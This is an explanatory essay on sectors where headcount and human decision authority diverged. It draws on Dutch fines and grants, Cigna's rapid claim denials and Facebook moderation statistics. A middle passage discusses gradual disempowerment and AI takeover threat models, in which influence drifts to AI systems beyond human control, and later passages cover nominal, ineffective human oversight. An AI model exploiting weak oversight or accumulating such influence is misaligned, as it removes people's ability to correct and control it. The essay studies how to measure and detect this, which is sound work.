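# Sectors where employment and human decision authority moved in opposite directions

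## Jobs, decision authority and disempowerment

Automation can change both how many people an industry employs and how much people decide there, but changes in employment do not always show whether people are keeping control. Facebook went from 7,500 content reviewers in July 2018 to roughly 15,000 that December, according to Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018), while its software was already catching some posts before any reviewer saw them. Goldman Sachs had 600 people trading US shares in New York in 2000 and two by 2017, according to MIT Technology Review (2017). Automated programs and 200 engineers had replaced the others.

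The fact that employment and human decision authority can move in opposite directions matters to a debate about artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect AI to erode human influence gradually, without a dramatic takeover, and employment is the obvious statistic to watch for this. Its usefulness depends on whose influence is being measured and what kind.

*Headcount* is the number of people who do a kind of work, as employees or contractors, whoever pays them. It includes people paid by other firms because a company's own payroll can leave out much of its workforce. Facebook said in *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers* (2019) that most of its reviewers worked full time for partner firms. *Decision authority*, which is harder to define, is the power to decide what is done, and people can hold it at more than one level.

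### Who decides a speeding fine

The Dutch speeding fine is a good example of the levels. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how the fine changed when computers arrived.

Lawmakers decide in advance that a driver who goes 15 kilometres an hour over the limit owes a fixed sum, whatever the circumstances. This is a *rule decision*, a choice of goals, policies, models or limits that governs many later cases. When a car speeds past a camera, the camera photographs the number plate, police clerks enter the record into a computer, and a central collection agency's system generates and sends the fine. Whether this driver pays is a *case decision*, a choice about one item, and here nobody exercises any judgement over it. An official looks at the case for the first time only if the driver appeals to the public prosecutor. The prosecutor then makes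 a *review decision*, a choice to uphold, reverse or halt a decision that someone or something has already made or proposed.

Until 1990 people made all of these decisions. A police officer who stopped a car could let the driver off with a warning. If the driver refused to pay, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and after that a judge could hear the case. A prosecutor could also reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing, but the new law no longer allowed this. The change in the rules thus removed human judgement from decisions on individual cases and narrowed the review of those decisions.

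The *automated share* is the fraction of case decisions that take effect without a person having looked at them. For Dutch speeding fines it is close to one, since few drivers appeal. On Facebook it was evidently much lower in the period covered by the BBC's *Who's policing Facebook?*, when reviewers still made the initial decision on posts that AI had not already caught.

Like parliaments, the people who turn statutes into code make decisions about rules, because they have to define vague terms and decide how one step leads to the next. The designers of the Dutch student-grant system had to do this for travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their reading of the law. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that system designers and their legal colleagues now have the kind of discretion that officials at the counter used to have.

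### Formal and real authority

A job title or signature is weak evidence that a person decides anything. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) gives the standard explanation, which distinguishes *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what is decided. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. For example, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

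Their model has a manager and a subordinate choosing a project. The manager learns enough to choose for herself with probability *E*, and the subordinate does with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If she isn't and he is, she approves his proposal, because choosing blindly could turn out worse. His proposal therefore determines the choice with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. For example, if she masters half her files and he knows his 90% of the time, he effectively makes 45% of the decisions. If her workload grows until she masters only one file in ten, his share rises to 81%, even though her right to overrule him hasn't changed.

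A manager can lose real authority because she is overloaded, because decisions are urgent or, less obviously, because her subordinate is good. Let *B* be what she gains from her own best project, and α the fraction of that gain she can expect from the project he would pick. Getting informed is then worth (1 − α*e*) × *B* to her. This is 0.55*B* when α is 0.5 and *e* is 0.9, but only about 0.1*B* when both are 0.95. A sensible manager therefore checks a reliable subordinate less, and she may well be better off even though she loses real authority.

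Aghion and Tirole's theory is about people, and not all of it carries over to software. Much of it concerns how subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when their boss interferes less, which has no obvious counterpart in a program. But the rubber-stamping result requires only an approver who usually knows less than the source of the recommendation and expects following it to turn out better than the alternatives.

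The Dutch student-grant office went through exactly this. In the 1960s its first computers stored records and printed the officers' decisions. Each automated step required the office to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s, according to Bovens and Zouridis, the officers were formally responsible for assessing applications but in practice pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. The law caught up in 1986. A new statute set out the assessment in detail, form processors replaced the officers, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Real authority had gone while the officers were still at their desks, and the formal authority and the jobs followed. (It would be a mistake to be too nostalgic about the officers. They sometimes gave a girl a smaller grant than a boy on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes.)

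*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a usable test of whether human approval is substantive in research teams that include AI. Approval is substantive only when the approver can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate the recommendation. Otherwise, approval risks becoming a formality, and the approver may be blamed for outcomes they could not control. Adding explanations or confidence scores to the recommendation does not reliably fix this.

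Decision authority is harder to measure across a whole industry. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but they warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. A low count could also come from excellent recommendations or from an approver who has stopped reading them. There is also little research to draw on. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centred technology at work and found only 14 with direct evidence on who holds decision authority.

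*Strategic control is* real authority over rule decisions, including the power to change the system or stop it. People can have it without handling individual cases.

### Disempowerment, and who gains

Losing authority over one kind of decision at work is a much smaller loss than disempowerment. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the word to mean that humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. If AI supplies the labour and thought more cheaply, the systems could gradually stop serving what people want, even if no machine tries to seize power.

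They distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may stay prosperous or even grow richer while their share of influence over the economy or the state shrinks. Politicians might still pass the laws but rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. This is the grant officer's position on a national scale. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to secure even basic needs or freedoms.

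Duration matters too. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reserve the term *permanent* disempowerment for cases where people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and also any realistic means of getting it back. Delegation alone doesn't meet that standard, because people who delegate may keep the ability to revise the arrangement. Dutch voters can still elect a parliament that rewrites the speeding law. A sensible working definition for judging particular industries sits between a lost task and a lost civilisation: disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's ability to influence the systems they live under. (The word also has a more personal use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies *situational* disempowerment, as when someone lets a chatbot script a value-laden personal decision and then follows the script word for word. That is a separate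 question from who runs an industry.)

None of this settles whether the influence people lose will pass to machines, so that no human effectively controls the outcome, or to other people who control the machines. Kulveit and colleagues note that the debate often focuses on AI concentrating power in a small group of humans, and they ask readers to consider also that much of that power may go to AI systems at the expense of humans generally. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) calls humanity *disenfranchised* to the extent that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation. Under that definition, a dictator who ruled the world through AI would not have disenfranchised humanity, because one human would still be deciding, although Bales accepts that everyone else would be disempowered. Most people might find it hard to tell such a dictatorship from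 a world controlled by AI systems.

In workplaces, the two kinds of loss often occur together. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) examines firms that take advice from commercial language models. A manager may still make the final decision while the model proposes the options and frames the trade-offs. Park, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, attributes part of that control to the vendor, whose training limits how far a customer's instructions can change the model's recommendations. Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas, each with two possible answers, and compared a Llama model from before such training with one from after it. The trained version was substantially less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave it good reason to. The evidence for closed commercial models is indirect, because Park could observe their rigidity but not its cause.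 Still, a firm in this position has given up some authority, part of it to people at another company. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expects the same on a larger scale. If people delegate more and more to tools from the top two AI companies, the expert predicts, the owners of those companies will gain influence as everyone else's ability to think critically declines.

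Discretion over speeding fines has stayed mostly with people, but it has shifted from police officers and prosecutors to lawmakers and system designers.

### The claim under test

Headcount can rise or fall, and human authority can fall or hold up, which makes four combinations. Each has at least a candidate.

| | Human authority fell | Human authority held or rose |
|---|---|---|
| **Headcount rose** | Outsourced content moderation up to 2022 (case decisions) | Possibly radiology, if doctors keep deciding on scans as their numbers grow (case decisions) |
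| **Headcount fell** | Dutch student grants (case decisions) | Share-trading desks (rule decisions) |

The brackets are there because an industry's box can depend on which level of decision is considered. Trading programs took over placing orders, so at the level of individual cases, the trading desk belongs in the bottom left with student grants. Content moderation might move to the right if the level considered were who writes the rules on what users may post. The two best-known cases therefore differ partly because they are judged at different levels, and a fair comparison has to use the same level throughout.

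People usually cite such cases to show that employment trends are poor evidence about disempowerment. This claim has a weak form and a strong form, and it is easy to argue for one and conclude the other.

The weak form of the claim is that a change in an industry's headcount is not enough to tell whether humans kept their decision authority. One solid example of humans keeping authority as headcount fell, and one of humans losing it as headcount rose, are enough to establish this.

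The strong form of the claim is that authority is about as likely to have fallen in industries that shed workers as in industries that hired them, so employment figures are almost no help in estimating whether it fell. Suppose, for illustration, that authority fell in 80% of the shrinking industries and 30% of the growing ones. There would be many exceptions, so the weak form would be true, but the strong form would be badly wrong because employment would still be useful evidence about authority.

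Cases chosen because they are exceptions cannot support the strong form of the claim, however many there are. Supporting it would take a comparison that also included industries where jobs and authority moved together. Anyone defending the strong form would also have to address the argument from Kulveit and colleagues that people have influence partly because others need their labour, so mass job loss could weaken them even if a few humans kept firm control of every system. But Kulveit and colleagues consider employment alone an insufficient measure. Along with labour's share of national income, they want to track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make and the amount of money those systems spend unsupervised.

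## Why headcount and decision authority can separate

A company hires reviewers according to how many cases people have to handle. Their combined decision authority depends on what fraction of all cases reaches them and whether they can change the result. If the total number of cases is growing fast, reviewers can handle more cases each year while deciding a shrinking fraction of the total.

The arithmetic fits on one line:

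reviewers needed = cases per day × share sent to people ÷ cases each person handles per day

If a platform receives 1 million cases a day and sends 60% of them to people who each handle 400 a day, it needs 1,500 reviewers. If it receives 10 million cases a day some years later, but software settles all but 12% of them and people handle the rest at the same pace, it needs 3,000 reviewers.

| | Before | After |
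|---|---|---|
| Cases per day | 1 million | 10 million |
| Share sent to people | 60% | 12% |
| Cases people review | 600,000 | 1.2 million |
| Cases software settles alone | 400,000 | 8.8 million |
| Reviewers, at 400 cases each | 1,500 | 3,000 |

Headcount has doubled, and people make twice as many decisions as before. Software makes 22 times as many, so the human share of all decisions has fallen by four fifths. A visitor to the office would see no sign of this fall, because the number of people and the number of decisions they make have both grown.

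What makes headcount rise here is the growth in volume. If the platform had stayed at 1 million cases a day, sending 12% to people would have taken only 300 reviewers, and four in five jobs would have gone. The human share falls by the same amount in both versions. With ten times the cases, the share could drop as low as 6% before the platform needed fewer reviewers than it started with. (Speed matters too. If better tools let each reviewer handle 800 cases a day, the platform would end up with 1,500 people, exactly as many as at the start.)

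Volume may grow for reasons unrelated to automation, such as new users. But automation can also cause the growth, because decisions that used to cost too much become worth making. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) cites Bessen's 2018 argument that anyone estimating AI's effect on employment has to consider its effect on demand, and treats that argument as part of the standard picture.

The human share is a crude measure because some cases matter more than others. If software clears the obvious spam and people get the hardest 12%, human influence has probably fallen by less than four fifths. But someone has to choose which 12% people see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines how public services should check their AI systems, warns that appointing competent reviewers isn't enough, because oversight also depends on which outputs reach them. If the platform sends people only the cases on which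 the software has low confidence, any mistake the software makes with high confidence takes effect before anyone can catch it.

To show that this is happening in a real industry, a researcher needs the total number of decisions and the share made by people at two dates. The number made by people should rise while their share falls. Headcount figures alone would look the same if the company had given people more say.

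### Reviews that cannot change the outcome

So far the calculation assumes that a person who receives a case decides it, which is often too generous. Let *q* be the share of human reviews in which the reviewer could have changed the outcome. Then:

real human share = share sent to people × *q*

If 12% of cases go to people and *q* is 0.9, people have real authority over 10.8% of cases. If *q* drops to 0.25, that share falls to 3%. The platform still needs 3,000 reviewers, because the headcount formula does not include *q*. A *nominal review* is one in which the reviewer had no realistic chance of changing the outcome. It takes up working time, and so supports jobs, but gives people no authority.

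A low override count doesn't show that *q* is low, because *q* is about what reviewers could do. The value of *q* falls when reviewers lack something they need in order to disagree, such as evidence, time or the ability to stop or change the action, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls "causal power". The same work describes a 2022 study in which Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computer systems. Green concluded that people generally could not do what the policies asked of them. The study did not measure reviewers directly, but it suggests that a low *q* is common.

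### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has used a claims system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") for more than a decade. Cigna says the system covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. After treating a patient, a doctor bills Cigna with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Software checks whether Cigna accepts that diagnosis for that procedure. If so, Cigna pays automatically; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, to sign the denial.

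In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, citing internal records and former employees, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said 50 claims took 10 seconds. A single medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Two colleagues rejected more than 80,000 and more than 63,000, apparently in the same period. If so, these three people made most of the denials.

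At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, which is less than a third of one doctor's working time over two months. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 80 doctors working full time over the same period. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team designed the system, told the reporters that reviewing each rejection manually would mean hiring many more medical directors. Nominal review therefore let Cigna make many more decisions without a matching increase in staff.

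Cigna rejects this account. It says that it pays 94% of PxDx claims automatically, that PxDx denials are less than 1% of all its claims, and that patients have already had their treatment. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software but not "artificial intelligence or an algorithm". In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether services were medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no other. It wrote that its medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial.

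Most of this is compatible with ProPublica's reporting. The 94% are approvals, which nobody needs to look at. The dispute is over the other 6%, where its doctors have little to decide, even by Cigna's description. The software has already found that the diagnosis code isn't on the list, and a doctor who compares the same code with the same policy will usually reach the same answer. A different answer would probably require the patient's records, and former employees told ProPublica that medical directors did not see them.

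Cigna's better argument is that exceptions get sorted out later, since a doctor can resubmit the claim with a corrected code or the patient can appeal. But one of its own documents estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, did. His blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer finally reversed it, seven months after the test. (The chair of a US House committee also noted that about 80% of appealed denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans end in reversal. As ProPublica reported, that figure concerns requests for approval before treatment, so it says little about PxDx.)

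Cigna members sued the insurer in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits. It also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the remaining claims, because Cigna had shown that PxDx never handled their requests for coverage. But the judge let the other three argue that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and violated California law. The plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge found that Cigna's interpretation, which allowed an algorithm to decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button", conflicted with the plans' plain wording.

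The ruling doesn't establish that Cigna's doctors failed to review claims, because at that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true. In August 2026 the two sides were still questioning witnesses. Their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) lists two remaining plaintiffs and proposes January 2027 as the deadline for Cigna to oppose turning the case into a class action. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

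Slower review at the same company illustrates a higher *q*. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who checked files that Cigna nurses in the Philippines had prepared. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the mistake, which prevented an almost certain denial. By her account, her bosses told her to work faster or risk losing her job. If she had complied, Cigna would have had the same number of doctors, or needed fewer, and the baby's claim would probably have failed.

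### How to detect a nominal review

Review times are a good first check. If the average review is far shorter than the time needed to read the file, most of the reviews are nominal. Long review times prove less, because a reviewer may read everything and still lack the power to change the result. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), which calls the problem "fictional human oversight", proposes examining the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, and whether they could change outcomes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer *agreed* with the software, which companies could do cheaply. Someone could also plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

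A more direct method is to change the recommendation while keeping the case the same. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) did this in a field experiment at a selective college, varying which of two model scores admissions reviewers saw. The choice of score did not systematically sway their decisions. This is evidence that people don't always follow a model's score. It doesn't show that the reviewers would have caught a bad model, and the researchers warn against reading it as a general endorsement of human review.

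Other experiments have found the opposite. In a 2019 study by Green and Chen, summarised in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, participants made pretrial decisions from case files, with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions because they anchored on it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites other work in which people's judgement weakened even though they kept the formal right to decide. So *q* probably varies a lot between workplaces, and somebody has to measure it in each one.

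### Writing the judgement down

Jobs can also disappear while a few people keep control. This happens when someone turns case workers' judgement into explicit conditions that a program applies to every case. The case workers then have little left to do, but somebody still has to write and change the conditions.

Cigna's list is a simple example of a written rule. A nurse and then a medical director reviewed an ordinary medical denial, which could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it made more sense to pay every claim for cheap tests. Muney's team replaced this review with a list of the diagnoses that justified each test. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the list a test for nerve damage, which it had been covering for all conditions without review. Officials estimated that Cigna would then turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial.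 Cigna added the test even though officials expected the change to annoy customers.

That one rule decision settled thousands of cases every year. No reviewers lost their jobs, because nobody had been reviewing those claims. But where people already do the casework, the same step eliminates their jobs, as it did for the grant officers in the Netherlands in 1986.

The number of people who write rules depends on how often the rules change and how complicated they are, and hardly at all on the number of cases. If the platform with 1 million cases a day has 1,500 reviewers and 20 people who maintain its rules, it employs 1,520 people. If it then sends only 0.4% of cases to people, it needs 10 reviewers and the same 20 rule-makers. About 98% of the jobs are gone, but the 20 may have more authority than before, because there are no longer 1,500 reviewers who might interpret a rule generously or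 quietly ignore it. Share trading is the best-known industry to have changed in roughly this way.

Automation can leave many workers with little say or a few with a lot, depending partly on which tasks it takes over. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a finding by Autor and Thompson (2025) that when automation takes over the *expert* tasks in an occupation, the work opens up to more people and wages fall. When it takes over the *inexpert* tasks, the occupation employs fewer people at higher wages. If the expert task is making judgements, automating it would produce a growing workforce with less authority, while automating the other tasks would produce a smaller workforce that keeps its authority. This is only suggestive, because expertise and authority are different things. A highly skilled employee may decide nothing, and wages can fall for many other reasons.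 Still, when a workforce grows while its pay falls, there is reason to check whether software has taken over the judgement.

The people who remain have strategic control only if they understand the rules well enough to change them deliberately. Officials at Cigna could do this easily because they could read the list and estimate the effect of adding an entry. It is harder with a program that has learned its criteria from examples, since there may be no list to read. The people in charge can choose the program's goals and limits and review its results, but if they approve updates they can't assess, they are in the position of Aghion and Tirole's overloaded manager.

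One way to test strategic control is to ask the rule-makers to predict what a change will do, make the change, and compare the result with the prediction. They should also be able to stop the system when they choose. It is a bad sign if every change comes from a vendor or the software itself and nobody on staff has ever rejected one.

### Signatures the law requires

Some people keep their jobs because a company can't legally act without them. Many US states require an insurer's own doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. California law allows only a licensed physician or another licensed and competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of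 high-risk systems.

In the headcount formula, such a law sets a minimum for the share of cases sent to people, but usually no maximum for the number of cases each person handles. A company can therefore comply cheaply by making people work faster, and *q* falls as they do. The law then protects some jobs but not much authority. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites Green's conclusion that requirements for human oversight have repeatedly helped to legitimise algorithms whose underlying problems nobody had fixed.

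Comparing decisions the law covers with similar decisions it doesn't can show whether the law is what keeps people in the process. At Cigna, approvals go through automatically, while denials need a doctor's signature and get one. Cigna also says that PxDx is largely based on the process at Medicare, the public insurance programme, which rejects claims with unacceptable diagnosis codes without offering the treating doctor a conversation with another doctor. According to ProPublica, however, Medicare's automatic system rejects wrongly coded claims but doesn't refuse payment on medical grounds. If the two processes are as similar as Cigna suggests, the main reason Cigna's includes a doctor is that its denials legally count as medical.

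A change in the law would better test whether people are employed for their signatures. If they are, headcount should fall soon after the signature requirement is repealed, even if the software hasn't improved, and rise if the requirement becomes stricter. If the California court eventually requires a proper medical review of each PxDx denial, Cigna will need many more doctors or have to go back to paying the claims.

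### Decisions that train the software

Reviewers can also be valuable for the data they create. A program that learns to sort cases needs examples labeled with the right answers, and a reviewer supplies one with each decision. Developers train the program on these examples, compare its output with fresh human decisions, and retrain it when the rules or the cases change. They may therefore still need people to define correct answers long after the software has taken over the sorting. *Beyond accuracy*, for example, counted a model's answer as correct if it matched the labels human coders had assigned, although the coders could have been wrong too.

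Labeling cases to measure software's error rate can employ a lot of people even if the software decides every live case. If a platform's software makes mistakes about 5% of the time, measuring that rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence requires people to label about 1,800 randomly chosen cases (1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01²). This number is practically the same for 1 million cases as for 10 million, but it covers only one rule in one language. A full check of 20 rules in 50 languages takes 1.8 million labels. If each person labels 400 cases a day and works 20 days a month, a monthly check would take about 225 people.

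The reviewers have some authority as a group, because the software will imitate them, but each reviewer has very little. Each label is one among thousands, and one that departs from the guidelines may count as an error. Most of the authority lies with whoever writes the guidelines and decides which labels to use. The reviewers also have an awkward incentive, since their good work helps the company send fewer cases to people. Whether their jobs last depends on how quickly new rules, languages and ways of evading the rules make the old examples useless.

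Training work is fairly easy to recognize. Reviewers receive cases the software has already settled, or several reviewers receive the same case so that the company can compare their answers. Hiring depends more on new rules and languages than on the number of cases, and the company employs more reviewers than the headcount formula predicts from its live cases. The plainest sign is that a reviewer's decision changes the next version of the software but has no effect on the case being reviewed.

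## Content moderation to 2022, when reviewers and automated decisions both multiplied

Facebook's reviewers helped train its software as they decided live cases. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, says it uses every reviewer decision for this training (Meta, 2024). Between 2017 and 2022 it hired thousands of reviewers and automated many more decisions than they could have made, so content moderation became a standard example of an industry that took on people while handing control to machines. The hiring is easy to document, but the claim about control is true of only some decisions, and the statistic that seems to support it does not measure control.

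### How Facebook removed a post

Facebook's Community Standards are its rules on what users may post. In Facebook's *Nov 13 Press Call Transcript* (2019), Monika Bickert explained that the team she led wrote these rules, engineers under Guy Rosen built the software that detected violations, and reviewers applied the rules.

The rules had to be simple enough for thousands of people to apply in the same way. Mark Zuckerberg gave an example at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in March 2021. Facebook largely deferred to the WHO and the CDC on which claims about Covid vaccines were harmful, then turned their advice into "very simple protocols" that reviewers could follow without medical training and engineers could build into software. Some rules are harder to simplify. For instance, Facebook needs information, usually from a relative, before it removes a dead person's account. Rosen (2020),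 in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, explains that such policies often need specialised teams.

When someone posts, software checks the post against the rules. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes two steps. A model predicts whether the post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system then determines whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. Choosing how confident the model must be before the system deletes anything is also a rule decision, and it probably falls to engineers more than to Bickert's team.

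Facebook had let software act first on spam for years, according to King and Gotimer in *How We Review Content*. Software began removing some hate speech by itself later, in the second quarter of 2019, according to Rosen (2019) in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition*. It removed only posts that were nearly identical to ones reviewers had already taken down, or that very closely matched common attacks. Reviewers made the final decision on everything else it detected.

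Matching software applies one decision to many posts, so a single mistake can wrongly remove many of them. In 2022, harmless videos ended up in Facebook's banks of known terrorist material, and the software removed posts that matched them. Meta (2022) gives this error as the reason terrorism removals rose from 13.5 million to 16.7 million in one quarter. The company eventually restored the videos.

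Posts that software couldn't classify with confidence went into a queue. A reviewer looked at each one, sometimes along with the comments on it, and left it up, took it down or passed it to a specialist. Auditors rechecked a sample of these decisions every week.

Users could appeal when Facebook removed their posts. In the third quarter of 2019, after stepping up enforcement against bullying and harassment, Facebook received appeals on about 714,000 posts removed for those reasons and restored about 99,900 of them, or 14%. From about the end of 2020, users could also take cases to the Oversight Board, an outside body whose rulings on individual posts bind the company.

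### Staff and software, year by year

| | Reviewers | All safety and security staff | Hate speech removed in a quarter | Share software found first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | – | – | 1.6 million (Q4) | 23.6% (Q4) |
| 2018 | 7,500 (July), about 15,000 (December) | 20,000 (target in July), over 30,000 (December) | 2.5 million (Q1) | 38% (Q1), 51.9% (Q3) |
| 2019 | – | over 35,000 (October) | – | 80.6% (Q3) |
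| 2020 | about 15,000 (June) | – | 22.1 million (Q3) | 94.7% (Q3), 97% (Q4) |
| 2021 | – | 40,000 (September) | – | – |
| 2022 | over 15,000 (January) | – | 13.5 million (Q2), 10.6 million (Q3) | 95.6% (Q2), 90.2% (Q3) |

Facebook said in 2019 that it had more than doubled its review team in each of the previous two years, so it probably began 2017 with fewer than 4,000 reviewers. The growth then stopped. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, put the number at 15,000, and in January 2022 Meta said its partner firms employed over 15,000. (Barrett counted about 10,000 people checking YouTube and other Google products, and about 1,500 at Twitter.)

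The figure of 40,000 in Wagner (2021), *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts*, covers everyone who worked on safety and security. Only about half of these staff were reviewers in December 2018, and by 2021 the proportion was probably below 40%. Zuckerberg confused the two counts when he told the House that 35,000 people worked through the review queues. The number of reviewers only doubled between 2018 and 2021, but comparing 7,500 reviewers in 2018 with 40,000 safety staff in 2021 makes it look like a fivefold rise. After 2018 nearly all the growth seems to have been in other safety jobs, which rose from about 15,000 to 25,000.

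Most of the detection figures come from Facebook's *Hate Speech* (2020). The 38% figure comes from Rosen's *Facebook Publishes Enforcement Numbers for the First Time* (2018), and the 97% figure comes from Facebook (2021).

For hate speech, the number of reviewers grew first and automated decisions followed. Facebook doubled its reviewers in 2018, before it let software remove any hate speech without human review. It then kept the number of reviewers flat while software's share of detection rose from about half to nearly all. Graphic violence is a better example of both growing at once. Facebook acted on 15.4 million violent posts in the third quarter of 2018, more than ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2017. Rosen (2018), in *How Are We Doing at Enforcing Our Community Standards?*, credits the increase to software that automatically applied earlier actions to identical or very similar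 posts. As the headcount formula would predict, Facebook could automate this much and still need more reviewers.

The gap between headcount and human decisions widened further in the pandemic, when people decided far fewer cases for months while headcount stayed flat. In March 2020 Facebook sent its reviewers home, decided that remote work risked breaches of privacy and security, and for a time relied more heavily on software. Barrett's count of 15,000 dates from June, when some reviewers were only just starting work again.

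### What the 94.7% measures

Facebook calls the last column of the table the *proactive rate*. It is the share of the posts Facebook acted on that software detected before any user reported them. A post counts towards the rate whether software deleted it or a reviewer read it and deleted it. When the rate for hate speech reached 80% in 2019, reviewers still made the final decision on everything except the near-copies and close matches.

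Zuckerberg blurred the difference between finding a post and deciding to remove it. Business Insider reported that he told the 2021 hearing that more than 95% of the hate speech Facebook took down "is done by an AI and not by a person". Rosen had been more careful, saying in AdExchanger's *Facebook used AI to identify 95% of the hate speech it removed* that software had "first detected" 95% of the hate speech taken down.

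The rate can also rise without any improvement in the software. Suppose software finds 80 of the posts that Facebook removes and user reports lead to another 20, so the rate is 80%. If reviewers then spend less time on user reports and remove only 10 of those posts, the rate rises to 89%. Something like this happened in 2019, according to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal obtained. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* carries part of the Journal's report, which found that Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. Both made its AI appear more successful than it was.

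The calculation excludes posts that Facebook never removes. In March 2021 a team of Facebook employees estimated that the automated systems were removing posts responsible for only 3% to 5% of all views of hate speech on the platform. Facebook replied, in ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%*, that hate speech made up only 5 of every 10,000 views and that its software also limited the spread of posts it couldn't classify with confidence. Both claims can be true, since hate speech can be rare even if software misses most of it. But removal statistics leave out decisions to limit a post's spread. When software hides a post from most of its audience, it has made much of the moderation decision, possibly without any human review.

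In the third quarter of 2022 the proactive rate for hate speech fell from 95.6% to 90.2%. If it measured how much authority the software had, people would have regained some of theirs that summer. In fact, engineers had used past appeals to teach the software to recognise things like jokes between friends, so it removed fewer posts by mistake. (Meta also changed how it calculates the rate in the following quarter, as Rosen (2023) notes in *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Fourth Quarter 2022*, so later figures aren't directly comparable.)

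### How much people could have reviewed

None of the five measures in Facebook's 2019 report recorded whether a person or software made the decision. The automated share therefore has to be estimated roughly from how many decisions the reviewers could have made.

When the Oversight Board began studying one of Meta's enforcement programmes, Meta told the Board that it was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules. If 15,000 reviewers had shared that work, each would have handled about 6,700 a day, or one every 4.3 seconds for eight hours without a break. At a more plausible 400 a day each, they could have handled 6% of the total, so software must have settled most of the rest. Barrett wanted Facebook to double its moderators and employ them directly. Doubling them would have raised the share to 12%, although the extra moderators might have improved the difficult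 decisions.

By contrast, people could have looked at every hate speech post that Facebook removed, and at many more that they left up. Facebook removed 22.1 million of these posts in the third quarter of 2020, which is about 240,000 a day, or 16 per reviewer. Reviewers could also have managed all the posts that users and software flagged as possible violations, which Barrett puts at about 3 million a day, or 200 per reviewer. The difference between 3 million and 100 million is probably mostly spam and other material that software dealt with alone.

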